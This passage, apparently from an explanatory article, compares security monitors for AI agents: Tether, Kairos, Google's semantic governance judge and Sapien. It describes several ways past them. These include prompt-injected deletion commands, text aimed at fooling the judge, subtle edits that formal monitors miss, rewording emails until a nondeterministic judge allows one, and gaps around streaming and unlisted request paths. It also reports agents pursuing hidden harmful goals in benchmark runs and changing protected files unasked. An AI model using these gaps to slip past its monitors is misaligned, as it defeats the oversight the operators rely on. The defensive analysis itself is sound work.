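*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor developed at Google DeepMind, Google and two American universities. One component, Isolate, runs each command and determines what the command did. A policy engine then applies the rules.

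1. Isolate starts the command in a temporary copy of the file system.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, write to it or connect to another computer.
3. It translates the system calls into a few kinds of action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
4. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request while the engine checks the actions so far, and then forwards or drops the request.
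5. If the rules allow every action, Isolate applies the file changes to the real file system. Otherwise it discards them.

The copy is quick to make because it duplicates nothing at the start. Isolate builds on a program called try, which Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*. The command reads the original files through an extra layer, and its changes go into that layer. If the command deletes a file, the layer only marks it as gone. Discarding the layer leaves the originals as they were.

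Lamprou and colleagues designed `try` to protect against accidents, and they don't cover programs that deliberately evade it. Tether must also handle hostile commands, so it adds the record of system calls and the proxy, and blocks some channels it can't trace.

Caper and Tether both keep the changes from the run they observed. If they ran the command again after approving it, it might do something different.

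However, Tether can't always undo everything a command did. Suppose a command sends a permitted request and then tries to change a protected file. Tether discards the file change, but the request has already gone out.

Tether's trusted computing base excludes the agent's own program, which is an advantage over FORGE and Microsoft's toolkit. The agent doesn't report its own actions, so it can't misreport them. The operator still has to trust the operating system, the tracing tool, the file system layer, the proxy, the policy engine and the code that translates system calls into actions.

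### One upload, two decisions

In the example that Sistla and colleagues use, an agent may read a company's server inventory, `servers.csv`, but the inventory must not leave the company. The agent may also upload a status report, `report.txt`, to the code-hosting site GitHub. Each file has a label. The inventory starts as Sensitive and the report as Public. A simplified rule reads:

```
on upload(file, host)
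if label(file) is Public
then allow else deny
```

The agent then runs three commands.

| Command | Action that Isolate infers | Decision | Report's label afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Upload the report | upload(report.txt, GitHub) | allowed | Public |
| 2. Copy the inventory over the report | copy(servers.csv, report.txt) | allowed, because no rule forbids it | Sensitive |
| 3. Upload the report | upload(report.txt, GitHub) | denied | Sensitive |

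The first and third commands are identical. The engine denies the third because the second changed the report's label. Labels run from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret, and a copy gets its label from this formula:

label(copy) = label(original) ⊔ label(folder)

The symbol ⊔ picks the stricter of two labels. Here the original is Sensitive and the folder is Public, so the report becomes Sensitive.

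If the agent copied the inventory to a temporary file and then copied that file over the report, the label would move with the data, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Because a copy replaces the old contents, copying a public template over the report would make the report Public again, but appending public text would leave it Sensitive.

Cedar would return the same decision for both uploads because it keeps no record of earlier events. Dogwood can search its event log for an earlier copy, but it doesn't label files. Sistla and colleagues show that each extra copy in the chain therefore needs another rule. A broader Dogwood rule could block uploads of every file written after the agent opened the inventory, but that would include unrelated public files.

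### When the agent reads the file itself

If a command prints the inventory on the screen, the file's contents enter the conversation, which doesn't happen when a command only copies the file. Tether can't follow the contents inside the model, so it keeps a separate label for the agent's context, the text the model has received. Reading a Sensitive file raises this label to Sensitive, and any file the agent then writes from its own context inherits the label.

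The fuller version of the upload rule checks both labels. Once the agent has displayed the inventory, it can't upload even the harmless status report to GitHub, because the model might have put inventory data into the request. This policy never lowers the context label, so the restriction lasts for the rest of the run. Sistla and colleagues say an action for lowering labels would be easy to add, but someone would then have to decide when the agent may use it.

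Isolate also can't track how data moves inside a program. If a script opens the inventory and writes a new file, the system calls don't show whether the new file contains inventory data or only today's date. Isolate therefore treats the new file as containing inventory data and labels it Sensitive, which avoids missed leaks but causes false alarms.

### What Lean proves

Sistla and colleagues wrote their 24-rule policy in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved seven statements about the policy. The statements cover every sequence of permitted actions, however long, whereas Cedar Analysis covers every possible request, but only one at a time.

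| Statement | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| No secret access | Secret data entering the agent's context, if the run starts without any |
| No tainted escalation | The agent gaining administrator rights after it has seen Sensitive, Secret or untrusted data |
| System integrity | Changes to protected system files, apart from listed exceptions |
| No tainted protected edits | Changes to any protected file except caches, after the agent has seen such data |
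| No exfiltration | Secret data leaving the local machine or network, and Sensitive data going further than the application's own services |
| Host blocklist | Data going to a blocked host |
| Host allowlist | Traffic with undeclared outside hosts, if the operator has listed the permitted ones |

The first statement shows how such a proof works. The context label starts at Sensitive or lower. Only two actions can raise it, reading a file and receiving data from the network, and the policy denies both when the data is Secret. After an allowed read or receipt, the context takes the stricter of its own label and the data's label, and both are at most Sensitive. No single action can raise the label above Sensitive, so no sequence of actions can either. The full proof must also show that secret data can't be copied and then enter the context under a lower label.

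A language model wrote the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks each step and rejects a faulty proof. People still have to decide whether the seven statements express what the company wants.

Sistla and colleagues also proved some properties of the policy language. For example, a company can require a central policy that no team's additional rules can override. The order of the rules doesn't matter, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged.

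The proofs assume that the initial labels are correct. In the paper's default settings, an unlabelled file counts as public and trusted. The policy also allows any action that no rule forbids, the opposite of default deny. If the retailer forgot to label its customer list, Tether could let the agent upload the list without contradicting any of the seven statements.

### What only tests support

The proofs start from a list of actions, such as "copy" and "upload", and don't show that Isolate produced the right list. If Isolate missed a copy, the report in the example would stay labeled Public, and the engine would correctly apply its rule to the wrong label.

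Sistla and colleagues tested this translation with randomly generated chains of file operations. For each chain, they knew in advance which actions should appear and which labels should result. They ran the chain with real commands, chosen at random from the many ways to copy or combine files, and compared the outcome with the expected one. They fixed the errors they found, but further tests could expose more because Linux offers so many ways to move data between files.

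### Results on recorded runs

The evaluation used recordings of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software that runs as several connected services. In some recordings the agent did only its assigned task, while in others it also pursued a harmful goal. Sistla and colleagues replayed the commands through Tether and compared it with an open-source version of the automatic reviewer in Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 5. They tested that reviewer both with its normal instructions and with Tether's rules and labels added.

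| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked, MonitoringBenchHonest | Harmless runs blocked, LinuxArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 2.3% | 5.0% |
| Automatic reviewer | 315 of 344 | 35.3% | 5.7% |
| Automatic reviewer with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 | 14.7% | 1.7% |

Tether was the only one of the three to block every harmful run. On LinuxArena, though, the reviewer with Tether's rules raised about a third as many false alarms as Tether did and missed only 2 of 145 harmful runs.

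The 344 harmful runs are only those that Tether can model. Sistla and colleagues selected them in stages.

- They dropped runs that depended on outside services they couldn't imitate.
- They dropped runs that they couldn't replay from beginning to end.
- From the rest, they kept only runs in which every action happened in the foreground, Isolate could capture it, and Tether had a definition for it.

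The last condition excludes database work and programs that keep running in the background, both common in real software projects. It also excludes harm that can be recognised only by reading the content, where a language model has an advantage. The comparison therefore favours Tether, and the result doesn't mean Tether blocks every harmful run in the two benchmarks.

In a separate analysis of runs outside this selection, Sistla and colleagues added rules that stop all background programs and database connections. With these rules, Tether could intercept another 36.3 percent of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 71.5 percent of the LinuxArena runs. But the rules apply to every operation of these kinds, even when it is harmless. A developer whose agent needs a database all day would have to approve the connections or switch the rule off.

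The false-positive rates may also be somewhat optimistic. A language model helped draft the policy, and the researchers revised it after running it on benchmark recordings, partly to stop it from blocking harmless work. They also used each task's description to choose its labels and permitted hosts. A company with new tasks would have to do this work itself and might see more false alarms at first.

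In 50 of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, the agent changed a protected file without being asked to, for instance while installing software. In another 7, it contacted an undeclared host. Sistla and colleagues consider these denials justified and suggest that Tether could ask a person in such cases. In the other 17, the agent read files marked Secret or Sensitive, often by searching the whole disk. The search opened the files, so Tether counted them as read.

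When real attacks are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce many more false alarms than detected attacks. If 1 run in 1,000 were harmful, the average rate of 4.7 percent over both benchmarks would produce about 47 false alarms for each harmful run. Because the recordings were fixed, the experiment couldn't show whether an agent would recover after a denial, as FORGE's agents often did, or give up on the task.

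When Isolate took too long during the evaluation, the researchers counted the run as if Tether had let it through. This is the cautious choice for scoring attacks, and it affected only one harmful run, which Tether had already blocked. In live use, the operator would have to decide whether a command that times out keeps its changes.

### Harm that looks like ordinary work

Suppose the retailer asks a coding agent to tidy up the refund program, and the agent has permission to edit the program's files. Refunds of up to $500 need no approval, but the agent raises that limit to $5,000 during the cleanup. It makes the same system calls as in any other edit, opening a permitted file, writing to it and closing it. No sensitive data moves and no protected file changes, so Tether keeps the edit.

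Sistla and colleagues concede that neither Tether nor any other formal monitor can catch this kind of harm without also blocking useful work. They estimate that 28.2 percent of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 percent of the LinuxArena runs in their separate analysis need a content check. They suggest adding trusted classifiers for such cases, but then the guarantee depends on the classifiers being right.

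The retailer could write a rule that protects the file containing the refund limit. This would work for a limit somebody has thought to protect, but it would also stop the agent from making legitimate changes to the file. The retailer needs tests and human code review for the rest of the program.

Tether also can't ensure that an agent does something later. It can stop an agent from uploading a temporary copy of customer data, but denying commands can't make the agent delete that copy when the task ends.

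### Why a message is different from a file

Tether decides on each network request immediately. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that can postpone the decision. The monitor surrounds a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains the agent and all its tools. The agent can affect anything outside the machine only by changing files in the user's working folder, sending network requests or replying to the user. Kairos checks file changes and requests as they leave the machine and can release, refuse or defer each one.

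Postponing a decision is useful because later events may show whether an action is harmless or suspicious. For example, an online guide might tell the agent to install a script that runs whenever somebody saves a new version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would block ordinary work. Kairos can keep the script in a temporary copy of the folder and let the agent continue. If the script then tries to contact a site that the policy forbids, Kairos refuses the request, and a reviewer can discard the script.

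This works for files because only the agent sees the temporary copy. If Kairos throws the copy away, nobody outside can tell that the script ever existed. But once a mail server accepts an email, the recipient has a copy that the sender can't delete. A payment request can't simply be undone either. The company may be able to ask for the money back, but that is a second transaction that depends on somebody else's cooperation. Kairos therefore has to hold such requests before they leave.

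| Effect | How Kairos can hold it |
|---|---|
| A file change | The agent works with a temporary copy, which Kairos applies or discards later |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as sending a message | The request waits, and the agent receives a stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches information | Kairos can't postpone the decision, because the agent needs the real answer to continue |

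A stand-in reply can mislead the agent. If the reply confirms a refund, the agent might email the customer to say the payment has gone through when it is still pending. Kairos prevents this by settling the held request before anything based on the stand-in leaves the machine. If the reviewer rejects a held request, Kairos notifies the agent, but it can't remove the false reply from the agent's memory.

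### Who decides the postponed cases

Kairos releases an effect without review if the important values in it, such as the recipient of an email, come from a trusted source and the recipient is allowed to receive the data. It sends most other cases to a reviewer, either a person or a language model. The reviewer can't override a refusal by the policy. If the model gives no usable answer, Kairos treats this as a refusal.

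Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing leaves the virtual machine before Kairos releases it, provided that the machine has no other exits and the host computer is secure. The guarantee doesn't cover whether Kairos releases the right things. Kairos compares the values that leave the machine with those that came in, rather than tracing data inside it as Tether does, so it may fail to recognise sensitive data that the agent has rewritten.

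In tests on AgentDojo, the benchmark also used for FORGE, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0 to 2.7 percent. The agent completed 85.1 percent of its ordinary tasks, about as many as without protection. When Hempel and colleagues refused every deferred effect instead of asking the reviewer, the agent completed only 42.7 percent. Most of the security therefore came from the policy, while the reviewer let the agent complete enough tasks to be useful.

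AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so the researchers ran these tests without the virtual machine and passed each tool call to Kairos through an adapter. The results measure how well the policy and the reviewer decide when given named tools and arguments. In real use, Kairos would receive file changes and network requests, which reveal less about an action's purpose.

Holding effects also becomes harder as a task grows. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks under attack, the agent completed 37.1 percent with Kairos, compared with 55.5 percent reported for an unprotected agent. Later steps often depended on effects that Kairos was still holding. The prototype can hold only one group of connected effects at a time, so a new request that changes something elsewhere forces a decision on the group already waiting. A model acting as reviewer can answer within seconds, but if the reviewer were a manager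 who took two hours to reply, the agent would have to stop and wait.

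## Google's semantic policies and Sapien: language models as judges and authors of rules

Some company rules are hard to write as exact conditions. For example, a finance department may forbid sharing unreleased quarterly results outside the company. A policy engine can compare a recipient's address with the company's domain, but it can't find the results in an email by comparing fields, because the agent may have rounded or paraphrased them. With labels like those in FORGE and Tether, the engine doesn't need to read the content, but it could also block an email that only arranged a meeting.

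Google has two approaches to this problem, and both use a language model. In its semantic governance policies, a model judges each tool call while the agent works. In Sapien, a research system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, a model writes an exact policy for one task before the agent starts, and ordinary software enforces it.

### A judge between the model and the agent

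Semantic governance policies became available as a preview on 20 November 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*. A compliance team writes its rules in plain English. AgentCore would have a model translate such a rule into Cedar, and FORGE's developers have one draft Datalog, but Google's engine keeps the English text and a model interprets it again for every decision. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes the path of a tool call:

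1. The agent's program sends the conversation to its model through a server called Agent Gateway.
2. The model's response, which contains a proposed tool call, comes back through the gateway. The gateway holds it and looks up the rules for this agent.
3. The gateway sends the proposed call, the rules and the chat history to the policy engine, where the judge compares the call with the rules and with the user's request.
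4. If the call passes both checks, the response goes on to the agent unchanged. If not, the engine replaces it with a denial message, and the agent's program never receives the call.

Google's judge checks traffic between the agent and its model, whereas AgentCore checks calls from the agent to its tools. The judge therefore covers only calls that the model proposes. It doesn't evaluate the actual refund call if a bug in the agent's program changes the amount from $90 to $900 after the response has passed, or if a nightly job calls the refund tool without using a model. Agent Gateway also carries traffic to remote tools, and access rules there can limit which tool servers an agent may reach, but they don't check calls against the English rules.

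### Three calls by a finance agent

Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* describes Google's example of a finance team's assistant that can find and open shared files, email people and delete drafts. Its single rule forbids sharing unreleased quarterly results outside example.com addresses until the earnings release, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority."

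| Proposed call | Company rule | User's request | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the controller | Allows company addresses | The employee asked for it | allowed |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Forbids both recipients | The employee asked for it | denied |
| Delete the drafts in the Forecasts folder, after reading hidden text in a planning document | Does not allow deletions | Nobody asked for it | denied |

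The company rule takes precedence over the employee's request to send the investor the results. An exact rule could also have blocked this email by checking the recipient's address, but the judge is needed to check the rule's other condition, whether the email contains unreleased results. The judge could allow an email to the same investor that only proposes a date for a call.

The deletion shows why Google also checks the request. The agent has permission to delete drafts because employees sometimes want that. A fixed rule would have to allow deletion in every task or in none. The judge can allow it when the user asked for it and deny it when the instruction came from a document. This check is on by default, even if the company has written no rules.

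A language model adds little when the rule is a numeric limit. One of Google's sample rules forbids automatic refunds above 75 dollars, so the model acting as judge should deny an 89-dollar refund. An ordinary policy engine makes this comparison in a fraction of a millisecond and never gets it wrong. In a sample log entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge used 1,859 tokens (the units of text that a model processes) to evaluate one refund.

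The judge is also poorly suited to checking approvals. Google suggests a rule that requires checking for approvals before the agent submits an invoice. But the judge bases its decision on the conversation, where "the manager has approved this" may have come from a tool or from the supplier. The engine returns only "allow" or "deny" and does not request human approval. Google offers that through separate controls, according to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026). Its Workspace servers make the user confirm before an agent sends an email or changes who can see a file, and cloud customers can require human approval before an agent changes live systems.

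### Outside the agent, but not deterministic

Where a check runs determines who can tamper with it, but whether it always gives the same answer to the same input depends on how it decides. Google's judge runs where it is protected from tampering, yet its answers to the same input can vary.

| | Exact rule | Model's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's program | An if-statement, or Microsoft's toolkit as a library | A rule in the system prompt |
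| Outside the agent's program | AgentCore's gateway with Cedar | Google's semantic policies |

The agent's program can't edit Google's rules or ignore a denial, because a denied call never reaches its destination. But the verdict comes from a model, and Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that verdicts may vary. She recommends first running the policies in dry-run mode, which logs verdicts without blocking calls, and combining the policies with other controls.

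The judge also receives the text that misleads the agent, because the chat history includes tool outputs. Hidden text that tells an agent to delete drafts may not affect a judge whose only task is to compare a call with a request. But an attacker who knows about the judge can also write text aimed at it, such as a false claim that the user asked for a cleanup earlier. Faisal reports that Google plans to test the feature on AgentDojo and publish the results in a later post. Until then, companies can measure how often the judge is wrong only through their own dry runs.

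### Where the earnings date comes from

The finance rule applies only until the earnings release, so the judge needs the date. Sehrawat advises putting such facts in the agent's system instructions. These are part of the application, since its developers write them and its program sends them to the model with every request.

The advice makes the rule depend on the application again, because the policy engine would still run outside the agent but would get the date from inside it. If a developer entered the wrong quarter's date, or forgot to update it after the company postponed the release, the judge would follow the rule correctly and still allow the email to the investor. An attacker who controls the program could enter a wrong date on purpose.

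The finance department could remove one dependency by writing the earnings date into the rule, which the compliance team controls and which can hold 5,000 characters. The judge would still need today's date, and Google Cloud lists no clock among the judge's inputs. The user's request has the same weakness as the earnings date because the gateway takes the request from the conversation that the agent's program sends. A compromised program could invent a message in which the user asks for the deletion. The check on the user's request therefore protects against a misled model only if the program passes on the conversation accurately.

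### Responses without a verdict

Google's engine doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them. Google Cloud's troubleshooting guide says streaming can result in "no verdict or an error" and recommends turning it off. An error stops the call, but a missing verdict may let it through, so the finance team should test whether a forbidden email is blocked with streaming on.

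The gateway also skips evaluation when a request's path doesn't match the operator's list, which has one entry for each type of model service. If a developer switches to a model with a path that isn't on the list, the judge never receives its responses. Google's sample configuration sets "failOpen" to false, so the gateway should block responses when it can't reach the engine, but this doesn't affect responses the gateway never tries to send there.

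Text-only replies also go unevaluated. The finance agent could therefore harmlessly include the results in its answer to the employee, but it could also leak them in a chat with an outside customer.

### Sapien: a policy written for one task

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same difficulty as Google's intent check, which is that no fixed rule about a payment tool fits every request. Sending money is right when the user asks the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week", but it is theft when the user asks for a summary of the inbox.

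Sapien writes a new policy for every request. A language model, the generator, receives only the user's request and the documentation of the available tools. It drafts a policy, checks the draft against a list of common mistakes, and corrects it before the agent starts work. Since the generator hasn't read any emails or web pages, text planted in them can't influence the policy.

For the refund, the policy might look like this in outline:

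```
first  list_transactions, and save the result as "history"
then   send_money, if
           the recipient sent money last week, according to history
           the amount appears in last week's part of history
```

The user's request contains neither the name nor the amount, so the generator can't write them into the policy. Instead, it specifies where they must come from. This makes the policy stateful, meaning that what the agent may do next depends on what it has already done and found. The policy blocks any payment made before the agent has listed the transactions, and any payment to someone who isn't in the list. But each condition tests only one argument, so if two people sent money last week, the agent could pay one of them the amount the other sent.

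A policy can put tool calls in sequence, offer alternatives, allow repetition, or let two subtasks run interleaved. The conditions on arguments are short Python functions that the generator also writes. Two further devices cover what it can't settle in advance:

- **Deferred parts.** If the user writes "do the tasks on my TODO list", the first policy allows only fetching the list. The generator then reads the list and writes a policy for the tasks on it. Whoever can edit the list can thereby extend the policy, but the user has delegated that power by asking.
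- **Questions to a model.** If the user wants a summary of a file emailed to Alice, a condition can ask a model whether the draft is a faithful summary. A planted instruction could fool this model. The other conditions still hold, so the attacker could change what Alice reads but not send it to someone else.

### How Sapien follows a run

Sapien turns the policy into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each allowed tool call leads from one state to the next. It keeps a set of configurations (q, ρ), where q is a state and ρ contains the saved results of earlier calls. A call may run only if at least one configuration permits it.

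Sapien needs several configurations because a call can fit the policy in more than one way. In one of the paper's examples, the user wants an invoice from Acme forwarded to accounting and a question from Bob answered. Each subtask is a search followed by an action, and the policy doesn't specify the search terms.

| Agent's call | Configurations that remain |
|---|---|
| Search for "Bob" | Two, because this could be the search for Bob's question or for the invoice |
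| Search for "Acme" | Two, one for each way of matching the searches to the subtasks |
| Forward email 9 | One, in which the "Acme" search found the invoice |
| Reply to email 7 | The same one, after a check against the results of the "Bob" search |

If the agent tried to forward an email that neither search had returned, no configuration would permit the call and Sapien would deny it.

The agent's program calls Sapien before and after each tool call. Tiffany and colleagues assume that nothing bypasses Sapien, that the tools work as documented, and that the request comes from the user. They also assume that an attacker can take full control of the agent's model, even by changing its weights, but cannot take over the program. In this respect, Sapien's protection resembles that of FORGE's wrappers. The enforcer also runs Python written by a model, in some cases after that model has read a web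 page, so an operator should isolate that code from everything else.

### Denials go to the agent

When Sapien blocks a call, the agent receives a message that names the argument and the condition it failed, along with the condition's source code, and can try again. Sapien doesn't ask the user, which Tiffany and colleagues argue would shift the burden of enforcement onto the user.

This worked well on long tasks. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks with 32 real applications, the agent resolved 84 percent of the blocked actions within one retry. On the short tasks of AgentDojo, the agent followed only 17 of 54 denials with an allowed call, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a denial failed. The blocked call in these short tasks was usually the main action, such as changing a payment, and the agent had no other way to complete the task.

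A user who isn't told about a denial can't correct a faulty policy either. Tiffany and colleagues leave human confirmation to a separate check that runs after Sapien, because the request alone doesn't show whether a person should confirm a large transfer. The retailer's rule about refunds above 500 dollars would belong in that check.

### Attacks that the policies permit

Most security tests plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it, so any policy looks good if the model resists on its own. Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and that every question to a model got the answer the attacker wanted. They then asked whether the policy permitted any series of calls that reached the attacker's goal. A program checked whether the policy blocked a tool the attack needed, and a model searched for a permitted series of calls that would reach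 the goal. People decided the remaining cases.

They compared Sapien with an allow list, in which a model chooses the permitted tools for each task but sets no conditions on how the agent uses them.

| Test | Attacks ruled out by the allow list | Attacks ruled out by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7 to 86.8% | 93.2 to 95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
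| Toolathlon, 40 attacks on 20 tasks, four models | 22.5 to 35.0% | 62.5 to 85.0% |

The researchers wrote the Toolathlon attacks themselves and aimed them at tools that the task needs. One attack, for example, changes "reject" to "strong hire" in a summary of job interviews. An allow list can hardly stop such attacks, which explains part of its low score. The figures also aren't comparable with FORGE's 0.9 percent on AgentDojo, which counts attacks that succeeded against a working model rather than attacks that a policy would have permitted.

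More than 80 percent of the permitted attacks on both benchmarks depended on meaning, usually the wording of a message or file. In AgentDojo, one attack that only asked the agent to output a certain sentence accounted for 36 percent of the permitted attacks. Sapien can't block it because a final reply involves no tool call. Another 16 percent used tools for reading, which the policies often left unrestricted so that the agent could explore.

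The rest came from policies that were looser than they could have been. One policy specified which payment the agent could change but not the new recipient. In another, the generator got a parameter's name wrong, so the condition had no effect and the real parameter was left unrestricted. This accounted for 1.8 percent of the permitted attacks on AgentDojo and 16 percent on Toolathlon.

### The cost in finished tasks and time

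Sapien's policies stopped little legitimate work. With a policy, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks that all four models tried, it succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without.

Tasks often failed because the generator guessed wrongly about data it hadn't seen. One policy used "London Luxury Hotel", the name in the request, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another task, the model answering a question in a policy condition rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system stored it as a one-time payment. The generator can't check such details because it is isolated to protect it from planted text.

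The larger drawback is the added delay. On Toolathlon, writing the policy took 148 seconds on average, and a task took 679 seconds instead of 548. The delay was proportionally greater on AgentDojo because its tasks are short. They averaged 66 to 144 seconds with a policy and 12 to 62 without one. Checking a call against the finished policy took less than a millisecond, excluding any queries to a model.

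### The same requests under both systems

Suppose an employee tells the finance agent, "Read the planning document and email the controller a summary of the results." The document contains the hidden instruction to delete the drafts. Google's judge receives the proposed deletion together with the conversation and should deny it because the employee didn't ask for it. A sound Sapien policy would allow only reading the document and sending one email, so the enforcer would deny the deletion whatever the document said.

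If the employee then writes, "Send the results to our investor," Google's judge denies the email under the company rule. Sapien would allow it, because it bases its policy on the user's request and does not check whether that request is allowed. Sapien protects users from their agents, so a company would need another engine to enforce its own rules on users.

Both systems depend on a model being right, at different moments.

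| | Google's judge | Sapien's generator |
|---|---|---|
| When the model can err | At every proposed call | When it writes the policy, and again for deferred parts and questions to a model |
| What it has read by then | The conversation, including text from outsiders | The request and the tool documentation, plus delegated text for deferred parts |
| A typical error | It takes a paraphrase of the results for harmless small talk | It leaves the recipient open, because the request says "the controller" and gives no address |
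| What people can inspect beforehand | The English rule, but not how the judge will apply it | The finished policy, except for deferred parts |
| Whether the error repeats | The same call may get a different verdict next time | The exact conditions give the same answer throughout the task, but a new task gets a new policy |

Sapien's policies can be inspected, but the work is laborious because each request produces a new one, partly in Python. An employee who had to review them all day would tire of it, as managers tire of approval requests. Software can do some of the checking. As Tiffany and colleagues point out, comparing the policy with the tools' declared parameters would have caught the wrong parameter name. Someone who reads English needs to review a Google rule only once, but can learn how the judge applies it only from logged verdicts on past calls.

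Whether a policy gives the same email the same verdict every time matters most when an agent keeps trying. If Sapien's policy denies an email to the investor's address, it denies that email on every attempt. If Google's judge denied a forbidden email 95 percent of the time and each verdict were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts got through would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real verdicts on the same email are probably not independent, which lowers the figure, but a hijacked agent can reword the email each time. The finance team can limit the risk by stopping the agent after a few denials and by adding an exact rule that blocks any email to an outside address with an attachment from the results folder.
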